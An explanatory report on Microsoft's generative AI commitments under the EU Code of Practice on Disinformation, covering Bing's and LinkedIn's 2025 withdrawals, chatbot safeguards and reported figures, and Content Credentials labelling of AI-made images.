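# Microsoft's generative AI measures under the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation

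## What Microsoft promised under the Code and what it withdrew in 2025

The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation is a set of voluntary promises by technology companies, advertising firms, fact-checkers and civil society groups to limit false and misleading content online. Microsoft signed the 2022 version for its search engine Bing, its professional network LinkedIn and its advertising network Microsoft Advertising. It has reported on its work under the Code since early 2023. It soon had to cover generative AI (software that writes text or makes images on request) in those reports, because it added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023. On 1 July 2025 the Code was renamed the Code of Conduct on Disinformation and became part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society.

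Three of the Code's commitments apply most directly to AI-generated falsehoods, and Microsoft accepted all three for Bing and LinkedIn in 2022. In January 2025, less than six months before the Code became open to audit, it withdrew Bing from two of them and LinkedIn from one, and reduced what it had promised under the third for both services.

### How a company signs up and reports

The Code dates from 2018. The European Commission assessed how the first version worked and published guidance on that version's shortcomings in May 2021. The signatories then rewrote the text with many newcomers. Thirty-four organisations signed the stronger version on 16 June 2022, according to the Commission's launch press release, *Disinformation* (2022). The current text has 43 commitments, split into 128 measures, according to *The Code* on the Transparency Centre, the public website where signatories post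 their reports.

*The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022) defines disinformation broadly to include deliberate deception, influence operations, foreign interference and misinformation, which is false or misleading content that people share without harmful intent. A chatbot's mistakes fit most naturally under misinformation, since a wrong answer can mislead a voter even if nobody intended to deceive.

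Under the Code's preamble, each signatory picks the commitments and measures that are relevant to each of its services, lists them in a signed subscription document, and explains why it left others out. Microsoft can therefore commit to a measure for LinkedIn without committing to it for Bing.

Signatories report through "qualitative reporting elements", which describe policies, tools and partnerships in words, and service level indicators, which are figures, often broken down by EU country. Major platforms report every six months and other signatories once a year, as the European Commission explains. Microsoft's first report was its *Code of Practice on Disinformation Baseline Report* (January 2023).

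Measure 1.1 concerns keeping adverts and their revenue away from disinformation. Microsoft's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023), which covers the first half of 2023, describes Microsoft Advertising's policy and reports that the company prevented 1,574,221 individual adverts from appearing in the European Economic Area and listed 1,007 web domains. A conversion factor from the consultancy Ebiquity put the value of those adverts at €4,878. Microsoft's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2024), which covers the second half of 2023, gives no advert count. It explains that system upgrades now stopped the adverts earlier, leaving Microsoft nothing to count. If that explanation is right, the same change improved a safeguard and removed the evidence for it. A missing figure and a described policy are therefore both weak evidence of whether Microsoft kept a promise.

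### What the AI-related commitments ask for

Commitment 14 deals with manipulative practices. Signatories promise to adopt or strengthen policies against them and to agree on a common list of what they do not allow. The text names eight examples:

- fake accounts, account takeovers and amplification by bots
- hack-and-leak operations
- impersonation
- malicious deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video)
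- the purchase of fake engagement
- undisclosed paid promotion by influencers
- coordinated inauthentic accounts
- user conduct that artificially inflates the reach of disinformation

Of the commitments that mention AI-made content, only Commitment 14 requires demanding figures. Its Measure 14.2 has four service level indicators: how often the company found each tactic and acted on it, how many views and interactions the content drew before and after action, how far fake accounts reached real users, and how much of all content on the service was manipulative. Signatories must report the last two only where the necessary metrics exist or an estimate is possible.

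Commitment 15 is the Code's AI commitment. It applies to signatories that build or run AI systems and "disseminate AI-generated and manipulated content" through their services. They promise to "take into consideration" the transparency duties and the bans on manipulative practices in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. In June 2022 the Act was still a proposal, and Bing's chatbot would not launch for another eight months. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and the current text of the Code refers to the final version.

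Commitment 15 has two measures. Under Measure 15.1, signatories "establish or confirm" policies against prohibited manipulation by AI systems that generate or alter content, for example by warning users or detecting such content proactively. Under Measure 15.2, the algorithms that signatories use to detect, moderate and punish forbidden conduct must be trustworthy and respect users' rights. Neither measure has a service level indicator. A company can satisfy most of Commitment 15 by having a policy and describing it, so an outsider would find it hard to prove a breach.

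Under Commitment 20, signatories promise to give users tools for checking where digital content came from and how it was edited, or whether it is authentic or accurate. One relevant technology is Content Credentials, signed data attached to a media file that records its origin and how it was made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft co-founded, sets the standard for Content Credentials.

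### Which service accepted what

Microsoft's two reports on 2023 each have a table at the front listing the measures its services signed up to. Both tables show that Bing and LinkedIn accepted every measure under all three commitments, while Microsoft Advertising accepted none. The table below adds what happened in January 2025.

| Promise | Bing | LinkedIn | Microsoft Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
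| Commitment 14 (manipulative practices) | Accepted 2022, dropped 2025 | Accepted 2022, dropped 2025 | Never accepted |
| Commitment 15 (AI systems) | Accepted 2022, dropped 2025 | Accepted 2022, kept 2025 | Never accepted |
| Measure 20.1 (provenance) | Accepted 2022, dropped 2025 | Accepted 2022, dropped 2025 | Never accepted |
| Measure 20.2 (provenance) | Accepted 2022, kept 2025 | Accepted 2022, kept 2025 | Never accepted |

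Microsoft Advertising undertook to keep adverts off sites that spread disinformation, to keep disinformation out of the adverts themselves, and to apply a clear policy on political advertising, which it bans. It accepted none of the AI-related commitments, so it does not have to report on generative AI, and its entries on Measure 1.1 for 2023 discuss blocked sites and adverts without mentioning it. In its own subscription document of January 2025, Microsoft kept most of these promises for the advertising network but dropped Commitment 3, on cooperation across the advertising industry, and Measure 1.5, on accreditation. It also dropped the euro estimate, because the formula assumes that advertisers pay per thousand views and Microsoft charges them per click.

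Microsoft's reports also contain promises that fall under no numbered commitment. In the introduction to its September 2023 report, Microsoft listed aims for the following six months, including new provenance tools to help the public identify AI-generated audio and video, and building its "information integrity principles" into the AI systems in its products. In March 2024 it repeated both aims and added better detection and response. It also reported joining an agreement among 20 companies, announced in February 2024, to combat deceptive AI in that year's elections, and promised a service that would let political candidates sign their media with Content Credentials. These promises are more specific than Commitment 15, but the Code attaches no indicator to them, and a reader has to trace them from one report to the next.

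### What Microsoft withdrew in January 2025

In the 2022 preamble, signatories agreed to review their commitments regularly and to consider adding more. An amended version from October 2024, reproduced in the European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), also allows a company to unsubscribe from commitments that "cease to be relevant, pertinent and practicable". The company must first show a draft to the Task-force, a standing body that brings the signatories together and is chaired by the Commission. The preamble requires a discussion there but does not provide for a veto.

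Microsoft used this route for Bing. An executive signed the new subscription document in Dublin on 13 January 2025, though Bing's later reports date it 15 January. It fully replaced the document of 14 June 2022, and the cuts extended well beyond the AI measures. Microsoft's 2023 table lists 42 measures that Bing had accepted under Commitments 14 to 32, which cover manipulation, users, researchers and fact-checkers. *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), Microsoft's report on Bing for the first half of 2025, lists 12.

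Microsoft argued that the tactics listed in Commitment 14 mostly belong to social media and that the measures are "not sufficiently tailored to search engines". That is fair for much of the list, because fake accounts, bought engagement, influencer deals, coordinated accounts and user amplification all require a service where people post and follow. But deepfakes, impersonation and leaked material can also appear in search results, and Microsoft did not discuss them separately. It said Bing would continue to counter manipulation "independent of the Code". Even if it does, Microsoft no longer has to report on that work under the Code.

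Microsoft wrote that Bing cannot subscribe to Commitment 15 as drafted because it "does not 'disseminate' content" in the sense of the commitment. The company added that it would comply with the AI Act where the Act applies, keep developing its responsible AI programme, and work with the Task-force on wording that better suits AI in web search.

The wording gives Microsoft some support, because the commitment applies only to companies that both run AI systems and disseminate AI-made content. A search engine that links to other people's pages arguably does not disseminate them. By Microsoft's description, however, Bing in 2025 also wrote summaries, placed them above the ordinary results, and made images and videos on request. Whether showing a machine-written answer to the person who asked for it counts as dissemination is open to interpretation. But Microsoft had accepted the same verb in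 2022 and reported under it through 2023, when Bing already had a chatbot. The wording barely changed between the two subscriptions, while Bing generated more content itself. The stated reason therefore seems a weak explanation of the timing, even if it is a defensible reading of the text.

Microsoft's offer to help redraft the commitment has had no visible result. The current text still contains the word "disseminate", and Microsoft's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), the March 2026 Bing report, lists both Commitments 14 and 15 as "not subscribed".

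Microsoft withdrew from Measure 20.1 for a reason similar to the one it gave for Commitment 14. It read the measure as meant for content that people share on social media, and said Bing uses other methods to protect users from misleading results. It kept Measure 20.2 and did not comment on it.

Bing left Commitment 14 on the grounds that its measures suit social media. LinkedIn, which is a social network, gave a different reason. In its subscription document, LinkedIn (2025) called the commitment disproportionate to its risk of disinformation, which its own annual assessments rate as "Low". It objected in particular to compiling figures that, in its view, do not match how people use the site and would not materially reduce the risk. As a result of the two withdrawals, no Microsoft service now has to report the Code's figures on manipulative tactics, including malicious deepfakes.

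LinkedIn's objection to Measure 20.1 was narrower: it said the measure would oblige it to "develop" provenance technology, when it would rather adopt what others have built, such as the C2PA standard. On that reading, Measure 20.2, which LinkedIn kept, still commits it to act on provenance without requiring it to develop the technology itself.

LinkedIn kept both measures of Commitment 15, the Code's one commitment written specifically for AI, without conditions. It is therefore the only Microsoft service still subscribed to that commitment. LinkedIn's *Report March 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, is still based on the January 2025 subscription.

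Bing's reporting shrank as a result. In the September 2023 report, the joint entries of Bing and LinkedIn fill 27 pages on Commitment 14 and another five on Commitment 15. Bing's September 2025 report gives each commitment a single line. Its chapter on the integrity of the service still has an entry on Commitment 16, under which companies share information about influence operations, but Bing enters "N/A" for the one indicator there, saying it cannot trace a particular action to a particular tip. The chapter contains no figures on Bing in either this report or the March 2026 one.

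Other companies also cut back. When the Commission published the new subscriptions on 22 January 2025, Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* reported that several large platforms had considerably reduced their commitments or withdrawn from some altogether. It reported that Google, YouTube and LinkedIn had all left the section on fact-checking.

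### What changed when the Code came under the DSA

The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, endorsed the conversion on 13 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 July. The commitments stayed almost word for word the same, but their legal setting changed in two ways.

First, the Code became a benchmark that regulators can now use to judge compliance with Article 35 of the DSA. That article obliges very large platforms and search engines, including Bing and LinkedIn, to take reasonable and effective steps against the risks they have identified. The Transparency Centre describes the Code as a benchmark for companies "who fully adhere and comply with it", and under the preamble, signing up to all *relevant* commitments counts as a possible way of reducing risk. Whether Bing fully adheres therefore depends on who decides what is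 relevant. Bing can present 12 measures as full adherence if Microsoft's reasons for excluding the others are good, but otherwise it has left out part of the benchmark. The Commission and the Board did not settle this openly. Under the amended preamble, they based their assessment on the reduced subscriptions, and they still endorsed the Code.

According to IRIS Legal Observations' *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, they also asked signatories to implement "Structural Indicators", shared measurements of whether the Code reduces disinformation across the EU. In January Microsoft had withdrawn Bing from the commitment to develop them, saying such indicators are not relevant to Bing's risk profile.

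The second change is that, from 1 July 2025, the yearly independent audits that the DSA requires very large services to pay for also cover the Code commitments each service has accepted. Under the preamble, companies supply the benchmarks by which they claim compliance, and these may differ between companies. The audits don't cover commitments that a company dropped in January 2025, so auditors could never check Bing's compliance with Commitments 14 and 15 under the Code, but they can check LinkedIn's compliance with Commitment 15.

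The companies cited the prospect of audits as a reason for some of the withdrawals. LinkedIn did so for the commitment on media literacy, among others. It complained that auditors need fixed limits where the Code uses flexible wording. It had already had to set one deadline for all cases to satisfy the DSA's phrase "without undue delay", although a delay that is excusable in a natural disaster may not be on an ordinary day. It also complained that its auditor reported trivial lapses, each of which its management then had to address. Microsoft likewise cited auditability for Bing when it declined a measure on research funding and some duties concerning the Transparency Centre. Neither company gave this reason for Commitment 14 or Measure 20.1, and Microsoft did not give it for Commitment 15. The timing suggests that audits played a part there too, but the documents do not establish it.

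Bing must still assess and reduce risk under the DSA, which applies whether or not a company has signed the Code. The same is true of the AI Act's rules on labelling AI-made content, where they cover a service. By leaving a commitment, Microsoft ended its promise to report publicly on this work twice a year, under headings that outsiders can compare.

### Which Copilot products the reports cover

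Microsoft has often renamed its AI products, which can make its reports hard to follow. The September 2023 report refers to Bing's "new generative AI features", meaning the chatbot launched that February as Bing Chat. By the March 2024 report, it was called Copilot in Bing. Microsoft treated the chatbot as part of Bing Search in both reports, so the commitments Bing subscribed to also covered the chatbot, including Commitments 14 and 15 while Bing remained subscribed to them.

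Microsoft also uses the name Copilot for a chatbot outside Bing, but has no separate subscription to the Code for it. The company signed for Bing, LinkedIn and Microsoft Advertising, and the 2025 document describes Bing simply as an "online search engine".

The later reports set out Bing's AI features more precisely. In September 2025 Microsoft named four:

- AI-written summaries on the main results page, with a notice that AI generated them and links to the sources
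- Copilot Search, a fully AI-generated results page that went by the name Bing Generative Search until April 2025
- Bing Image Creator
- Bing Video Creator

The March 2026 report lists the same four, and adds that users can now upload images to base new ones on. The standalone Copilot is on neither list, so an outside test of "Copilot" is relevant to these promises only if the testers used a version inside Bing. Despite its name, Copilot Search is a different product from Copilot in Bing, so the 2025 reports do not simply continue Microsoft's 2023 account of the chatbot.

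## Checking the safeguards reported for Bing Chat and Copilot

Microsoft's two reports on 2023 describe a series of safeguards between a user's prompt and the chatbot's answer, and give figures for how often Bing applied one of them, the defensive search intervention. The descriptions make each safeguard's purpose fairly clear, but the figures do not show how well any of them worked. Bing applied interventions to 24.78 million chat prompts in the second half of 2023, but nobody outside Microsoft can tell how many of those prompts would otherwise have led to a misleading answer. Microsoft stopped reporting the chat count after it phased the chatbot out of Bing in October 2024.

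### From the prompt to the answer

The safeguards have to deal both with people who want the chatbot to write falsehoods and with people who ask an honest question and get a false answer. On an election day, for example, one user might ask for a fake news story claiming that polling stations have closed early, while another might ask when they close and be told the wrong time.

In its September 2023 report, Microsoft says its terms of use forbid users to create or share deceptive content, including disinformation and deceptive impersonation. The terms give the company grounds to act against a user who fakes a story, but they do not help a voter who has broken no rule. Users cannot post on Bing itself, and Microsoft acknowledges that it cannot monitor other platforms for material made with its tools.

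Next, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check the prompt for signs of harm. When a classifier flags a prompt, Bing can withhold the answer, steer the user to another topic or send them to ordinary search. This may stop the faker if the request is blunt, but a request for a short story about a chaotic election day is more likely to get through. The voter's question contains nothing to flag. Classifiers can also block harmless prompts. Microsoft reported that it monitors "conversation metrics" to avoid this, but it did not provide any.

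The model also receives a metaprompt, a set of standing instructions on how to respond that applies even when no classifier has flagged anything. But a model can fail to follow its instructions, and users can try to get around them, which is called jailbreaking. Microsoft listed jailbreaking among the new risks of chat, and every day its staff reviewed posts from the open internet about such attempts. Microsoft described the metaprompt's purpose but did not quote it, so readers cannot tell what instructions it contains about elections or news.

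The most important safeguard for the voter is grounding. Bing searches the web, bases its answer on high-ranking pages and links to them so the voter can check. Grounding makes the model less likely to invent things, but it can still misread a page or combine two pages into a false statement. In its March 2025 report, Microsoft (2025) also states that Bing's AI answers draw on web content "except in certain creative use cases", which could well include the faker's news story.

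A grounded answer also depends on the pages it draws from. Bing gives pages a "quality and credibility" score, and in March 2024 Microsoft listed the factors in a page's authority: which sites link to it, whether it exists only to attack people, whether it separates fact from opinion, and whether it is open about its ownership and sources. These are sensible signs of a trustworthy site, but they don't show whether a particular claim is true. A respectable local news site could do well on all of them while still showing the poll closing time from the last election.

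Bing's ranking also used reliability ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, and fact-checks published in ClaimReview, an open format that search engines can read. Microsoft reported that NewsGuard had rated more than 7,500 sites by mid-2023, but that in the EU it was available only in France, Germany and Italy. Such ratings help Bing avoid known bad sources. They are less useful for sites that nobody has rated, or for subjects with few reliable pages, which Microsoft calls "data voids".

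Once the model has written an answer, further classifiers and filters check it. Bing added filters to keep what it considers "low authority" content out of chat answers. This is stricter than ordinary search, where Bing usually keeps lawful pages in its index and ranks the low-quality ones lower. Such a filter can catch an answer based on a conspiracy site, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong closing time, because the error isn't visible in the text.

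Bing also tells users that they are dealing with AI, which may encourage the voter to check. Microsoft then relies on people to report problems. It put a feedback link at the foot of every Bing page, created report forms specific to generative AI, and had its operations teams review the reports. It can suspend users who break the terms, which might stop someone who repeatedly makes fakes. But a report can only correct the answer for later users, and the voter has to notice the mistake before reporting it. The entries on Commitments 14 and 15 in the two reports on 2023 don't include the number of user reports Microsoft received, prompts it blocked or users it suspended.

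Together, the safeguards look stronger against obvious misuse and obviously bad sources than against ordinary errors. Those errors matter as much as deliberate falsehoods, because the Code covers unintended falsehoods too.

### Testing, the waitlist and what changed by March 2024

Before the launch, experts from several disciplines ran many rounds of "red team" tests, trying to make the chatbot produce harmful answers and looking for ways to misuse it. Other testers looked for weaknesses without attacking it. Microsoft reported that red-team testers from different regions kept attacking the system after launch, and that it used their findings to expand the datasets it uses to improve the system. Such testing can find faults before the public does, but only those that testers think to look for. Microsoft published no results in the report, including how many attacks the testers tried, how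 many succeeded or how many of the faults it fixed.

Microsoft also used a waitlist to limit access at first, so that it could fix early problems while few people were exposed to them. It removed the waitlist in May 2023, about three months after the launch.

The March 2024 report describes much the same system under a new name. Microsoft wrote that Copilot in Bing "continues to rely on the same infrastructure and mitigations." The list of safeguards no longer includes the waitlist, the testers who did not attack the system, or the special report forms, though this does not prove that Microsoft dropped them. Microsoft added the Spanish news agency EFE and a journalism standard from Reporters Without Borders to the sources that help Bing judge pages for chat answers. It also mentioned yearly risk assessments that cover generative AI, but the larger changes concerned images.

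Microsoft had promised so little about chat answers that it is hard to tell whether it kept its promises between the two reports. The reporting form includes a question about what each company plans to do in the next six months. In September 2023, Microsoft answered under Commitment 15 that Bing regularly reviews its policies and adjusts them as needed, which is so general that almost any later report would be consistent with it.

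### What the figures for 2023 show

Microsoft uses the term "defensive search intervention" for several kinds of action on queries that are likely to lead to misleading material. In September 2023 it listed raising or lowering a site in the ranking, restricting search suggestions, and manual changes on subjects such as elections, medicines or COVID-19. In March 2024 it added promoting information boxes and public service announcements to the list. Because chat answers draw on Bing's ranked results, the interventions affect them too.

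The table shows the counts for both halves of 2023 and the second half of 2024. "Treated" means that Bing applied an intervention, and an impression is counted each time a treated query's results are shown to a user. The European Economic Area (EEA) is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The last column comes from Microsoft's March 2025 report, which the company calls its fifth under the 2022 Code. The table omits the first half of 2024, which the fourth report covered.

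| Count | Jan–Jun 2023 | Jul–Dec 2023 | Jul–Dec 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated chat prompts, worldwide | 7.167 million | 24.78 million | Not reported |
| Net new treated queries, worldwide | 619,700 | 2.9 million | 11.4 million |
| Suppressed search suggestions, EEA | 16.9 million | 43.3 million | 43.7 million |
| Distinct treated queries, EEA | 1,489,204 | 215,893 | 239,604 |
| Impressions of treated queries, EEA | 56.9 million | 6.1 million | 10.7 million |

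The number of chat prompts Bing treated rose about three and a half times from the first half of 2023 to the second. Part of that rise probably reflects wider use. The chatbot launched in February, so the first-half count covers less than five months, and a waitlist restricted access until May. Microsoft does not give the total number of prompts, so readers cannot calculate the share that Bing treated. If, for illustration, users had entered 700 million prompts in the first half and 2.5 billion in the second, Bing would have treated about 1 per cent in both periods. If the total had stayed the same, the treated share would have more than tripled.

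The European figures moved the other way. Distinct treated queries fell by 86 per cent and impressions by 89 per cent, while Bing was adding millions of queries to its treatment worldwide. Neither the table in the March 2024 report nor the definitions above it explain the fall, but the reports do make some explanations unlikely:

- **Gaps in the chat data.** The September 2023 figure includes chat impressions only from April to June. The missing months make that figure too low, so the real fall may have been even larger.
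- **Less use of Bing in Europe.** Suppressed suggestions in the EEA rose by more than two and a half times over the same period, which does not fit a collapse in searches.
- **An event in one country.** Impressions fell in all 30 EEA countries.
- **A narrower definition.** The definition became broader.

The remaining explanations are that Bing changed how it counts or ended some interventions on very common searches. The September 2023 report had a crisis chapter on COVID-19 and the March 2024 report did not, so Bing may have stopped intervening on popular queries about the pandemic. This is a guess, and Microsoft confirms neither explanation. Without confirmation, the fall could mean that fewer Europeans searched for risky subjects or that Bing protected fewer of their searches.

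Microsoft states that interventions apply automatically to queries in all EU languages, but in the second half of 2023, 14 of the 27 EU countries had only 358 impressions between them. Romania, with about 19 million people, had 68, while Ireland, with about five million, had 147,099. Bing may have miscounted impressions in the smaller markets, or the interventions may rarely have worked in some languages. The report does not address which explanation is correct, although the difference matters to Romanian readers.

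Even a complete count of interventions would be a poor measure of accuracy. Bing may have treated a prompt merely by ranking a reliable site higher, so it did not necessarily prevent a falsehood in each of the 24.78 million treated prompts. The chat count is not broken down by subject, so readers cannot tell how many prompts concerned elections and how many concerned medicines. It also lacks an error rate, which would show how often treated prompts still produced misleading answers and how often Bing failed to treat a prompt that needed it. Only outside researchers have published figures on the chatbot's errors.

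### Microsoft's reasons for the gaps

The Code asks for figures by country, but Microsoft gives none for treated chat prompts. It argues that a national breakdown is not feasible because Bing applies each intervention worldwide, and therefore in every EU country. This is a fair reason for not dividing the list of treated queries by country, but a weak one for prompts, since each prompt comes from a user in a particular country. In the same table, Microsoft reports suppressed suggestions and impressions by country, although the interventions behind them are also global.

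The European impressions cover all of Bing, including the chatbot, so they suggest a rough upper limit on how many treated prompts Europeans entered. If each treated prompt counts as at least one impression, that limit is 6.1 million, or about a quarter of the 24.78 million treated prompts in the second half of 2023. Microsoft does not say whether it counts them this way.

The Code also calls for figures on views and interactions before and after a company acts. Microsoft answers that users cannot like or share anything on Bing, and that its interventions are preventive, so there is no "before" to measure. Both points are reasonable for live use, but Microsoft could still run the same prompts with and without the safeguards and compare the answers. Its own programme is meant to measure how likely harms are, so the company may well have some figures of this kind.

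Microsoft considers the Code's indicator on the share of manipulative content inapplicable because Bing does not host posts. It also withholds its spam figures because it says it cannot separate spam that spreads disinformation from spam sent for other purposes, such as phishing. The spam argument is convincing, since a combined figure would mislead, but the argument for leaving out shares is less convincing. The number of treated prompts as a share of all prompts would have been easy to understand and would have shown whether the rise in 2023 was more than growth in use.

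### The figures after the chatbot left Bing

In October 2024 Microsoft launched Copilot as a separate service and phased out the version in Bing. The March 2025 report no longer includes a count of treated chat prompts, although the chatbot was still in Bing for the first three months of the period. Microsoft launched a replacement, Bing Generative Search, in the same half-year but gave no separate count for it. The worldwide figure of 11.4 million net new queries covers all of Bing, and "new" is relative to the first half of 2024, not 2023.

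In that report, the country figures for impressions add up to 10.54 million, but the printed European total is 10.74 million because it counts Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein twice. The total for distinct queries is a larger problem. In both 2023 tables, the EEA total is the sum of the country figures. In the March 2025 table, the country figures add up to 412,197, but Microsoft prints a total of 239,604. It may have removed queries repeated across countries, though it does not say so. Treated queries nearly doubled in a year if the country figures are summed as before, but rose only 11 per cent according to the printed totals.

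The gap between countries persisted. Romania held a presidential election in the second half of 2024, and Microsoft reported setting up extra channels for other companies to share information about the election. The table shows 143 impressions of treated queries in Romania for that half-year.

Microsoft also described the safeguards in less detail. Its March 2025 report still lists classifiers, the metaprompt, filters, user reports and red-team testing, but no longer mentions testers who attack the system continuously. Earlier lists named NewsGuard and others as sources of ratings for AI answers. Microsoft now refers only to "third-party partners", so readers can no longer check which ratings Bing uses or which countries they cover.

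Bing had left Commitment 14 by the time of the September 2025 report, which therefore dropped the general counts and kept only a table on the war in Ukraine. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft reported interventions on 763,081 war-related queries worldwide, with 6.19 million impressions. The EEA accounted for 36,693 of those queries and 665,055 of the impressions. Unlike the earlier chat count, these figures cover a specified subject, but they combine AI answers with ordinary search results, so they can't be used to assess Copilot Search separately.

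They also have the same geographic gaps. Twelve EU countries, including Estonia, Latvia, Slovakia and Hungary, have no figure, and Romania has two queries. Microsoft states that Bing automatically translates the treated queries into the other languages it supports, which makes the gaps harder to understand. Microsoft also says it revised its descriptions of the figures "for accuracy", but does not explain what was inaccurate. It had also seen attempts to exploit data voids about the war between Israel and Hamas, but entered "N/A" for the effect of its measures there.

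The March 2026 report uses the same definition for the Ukraine count. For Copilot Search, Microsoft again lists ranking, classifiers, filters, a metaprompt and user reports as safeguards. If the system flags a prompt or an answer as likely to give misleading information, it can still withhold the answer, change the topic or send the user to ordinary search. Asked under the Code how many times users violated the relevant policies, Microsoft replies that it "does not have data", because Bing has no news feed and users cannot share posts there. That explains why Bing cannot measure how far a falsehood spreads, but not why Microsoft cannot count the prompts it blocks or the users it suspends, since both happen inside its own systems.

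Both of these later reports offer a general assurance instead of such figures. Microsoft's own risk assessments under the DSA rate the remaining risks to elections, public health and public security as "Low". Microsoft also reports that it received no notifications during elections in either half of 2025 through the Rapid Response System, which signatories use to alert each other to urgent problems. The absence of alerts is mildly reassuring about search results, which anyone can look up. It is weaker evidence about AI answers, because Bing generates them for the person who asked and a fact-checker watching public posts would rarely see them.

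## Checking the labels on AI-made images and the AI features on LinkedIn

Microsoft promised in September 2023 to improve the labels on Bing's AI-made images, and says it did so within six months. It replaced a small Bing icon with Content Credentials, which can show what made an image and whether anyone has changed it since. Microsoft overstated the result when it wrote that this information "cannot be altered". A signature reveals changes to the information, but anyone can remove the information completely. Microsoft also delivered the election tools it had promised for 2024, though its signing tool was still a pilot at the end of that year. LinkedIn began showing Content Credentials in 2024. It published detailed counts of fake accounts for 2023, but no figures on deepfakes.

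### From the Bing icon to Content Credentials

In its September 2023 report, Microsoft wrote that every picture from Bing Image Creator had a modified Bing icon in the bottom left corner. It counted the icon as a "content provenance" measure, but the icon shows only which tool made the picture, not when it was made or how it was changed afterwards, and a user can crop it out in seconds. Microsoft said it planned to improve Image Creator's provenance tools in the next six months.

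In March 2024 Microsoft reported that pictures made with Copilot in Bing now had Content Credentials in their metadata, the data stored in a file alongside the picture, and that they also had a watermark. The entries on these measures no longer mention the icon, and they use the word "watermark" loosely. In one place Microsoft describes an "invisible digital watermark" that shows the source, time and date of creation. In another it refers to "digital watermarking credentials" and defines them as metadata. Unlike metadata, a true watermark is part of the picture, so a reader cannot tell from these entries how well the label would survive copying.

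Microsoft soon extended the labels to more products. Shortly before the European elections of June 2024, it said in a letter to the US senator Mark Warner that it added Content Credentials to all images from Bing Image Creator, Microsoft Designer and Copilot. It did the same for the image tools it sells to other businesses through its Azure OpenAI service. Warner had also asked whether Microsoft's licence terms require those businesses to label images in their own products, but Microsoft did not answer that part of the question.

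The March 2026 report is vaguer. Microsoft says it "continued to improve" provenance on Bing Image Creator and Bing Video Creator, but doesn't describe the improvements. It adds that the C2PA standards "are being integrated" into its AI image services, which is weaker than its statement to Warner and leaves out video, so readers can't tell whether every clip from Bing Video Creator has a credential. Microsoft also doesn't explain what a credential records when a user uploads a picture and Bing makes a new one from it. This omission matters more than it would have in 2023, because the uploaded picture could be a real photograph of a politician, and Commitment 20 covers edit history as well as origin.

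### How a credential works and how an image loses it

Suppose someone gets past Bing's prompt filters and makes a picture of a long queue outside a locked polling station. Under the C2PA standard, the credential works roughly like this:

1. The image tool writes a record that names the tool, gives the time and states that AI made the picture.
2. It calculates a hash, a string of characters that serves as a fingerprint of the file. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
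3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key, and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. When someone opens the picture in software that supports the standard, the software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If both match, it displays the record. If someone has edited the picture or the record, the check fails.

Microsoft's statement in its March 2024 report that "this information cannot be altered" is only partly right. A forger can change the date in the record but cannot produce Microsoft's signature for the new version, so the signature exposes the change. Microsoft described this accurately in the election chapter of the same report, where it wrote that credentials protect against tampering "by showing if content was altered". However, it repeated the stronger statement in its March 2025 report when describing Bing Image Creator.

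Removing the record is much easier than forging it. The person with the polling-station picture can take a screenshot, which creates a new file with the same picture and no credential. A website can also remove the credential accidentally if it compresses uploaded pictures and discards their metadata. In either case, no check fails because there is no credential left to check, and the software can't distinguish the picture from an ordinary photograph that never had one.

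A valid credential is therefore good evidence of where a picture came from, but nothing can be concluded from a missing one. Credentials work best for honest users, who have no reason to remove them, and are weakest in the case that most concerns the Code, when someone wants to pass off an AI picture as a photograph. Even a valid credential proves only who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since, so a misleading photograph can also carry one.

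A hidden watermark can partly make up for lost metadata. It consists of small pixel changes that people don't notice but a detector can find, so it may survive a screenshot that destroys the metadata. Heavy editing can still damage it, and viewers need access to the right detector. Microsoft named "durable media provenance and watermarking" as one of six focus areas against deceptive AI in March 2024 and listed it again in March 2025. Its use of "durable" suggests that it knew labels could get lost, although it also wrote about information that cannot be altered.

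Microsoft also described Project Origin, a system in which publishers register a fingerprint of a video or picture in a shared ledger that no single company controls. A browser later compares the viewer's copy with the registered one, which could help a reader confirm that a news clip has not changed since the broadcaster published it. As Microsoft describes the system, though, the browser reads a fingerprint embedded in the file, so the check again depends on data that has to stay in the file.

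The most useful figure would be the share of Bing's AI images that still have a readable credential after people post them elsewhere. Microsoft doesn't give this figure in its Commitment 20 entries in the two reports on 2023 or the March 2026 report. Commitment 20 has no service level indicator, so the Code does not require Microsoft to report this figure. In March 2024 Microsoft also mentioned research on how people use provenance tools, but reported no findings from it. Its entries show that Bing attaches labels, but not how often voters would see them.

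### The tools for candidates in the 2024 elections

Microsoft's election tools were part of its work under the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, a February 2024 agreement that LinkedIn also joined. The accord covers AI-made video, audio and images that fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates and election officials, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. Microsoft listed eight commitments under it, including assessing its models for risk and telling the public how it handles such material. The wording is cautious, with companies "seeking to" detect deceptive election content and "seeking to appropriately address" what they find. As Microsoft lists them, none of the eight commitments has a target or a deadline.

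Two years later, Microsoft dropped the commitment on building resilience across the industry and listed the other seven in almost the same words, this time under the heading for new measures. The list shows that Microsoft still stands by the aims of the accord, but it is not evidence of new work.

Microsoft announced its signing tool as Content Credentials as a Service. A campaign would attach credentials to its own pictures and videos, and anyone could then check that they came from the campaign and had not been changed. In March 2024 Microsoft planned a free trial for selected users, starting in the United States. That April it opened the trial to European parties and campaigns, and to news organisations around the world, as it announced in *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections*. European campaigns therefore had less than two months to learn the tool before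 the vote in June.

By the time of the letter to Warner, the tool was called Content Integrity Certify, and election authorities could use it too. Microsoft had added a website, Content Integrity Check, where anyone could look for credentials in a file. It had also worked with Truepic on a way to sign pictures, video and audio at the moment of recording. The two companies had earlier tested a similar idea in Project Providence, an app for documenting damage to cultural heritage in Ukraine.

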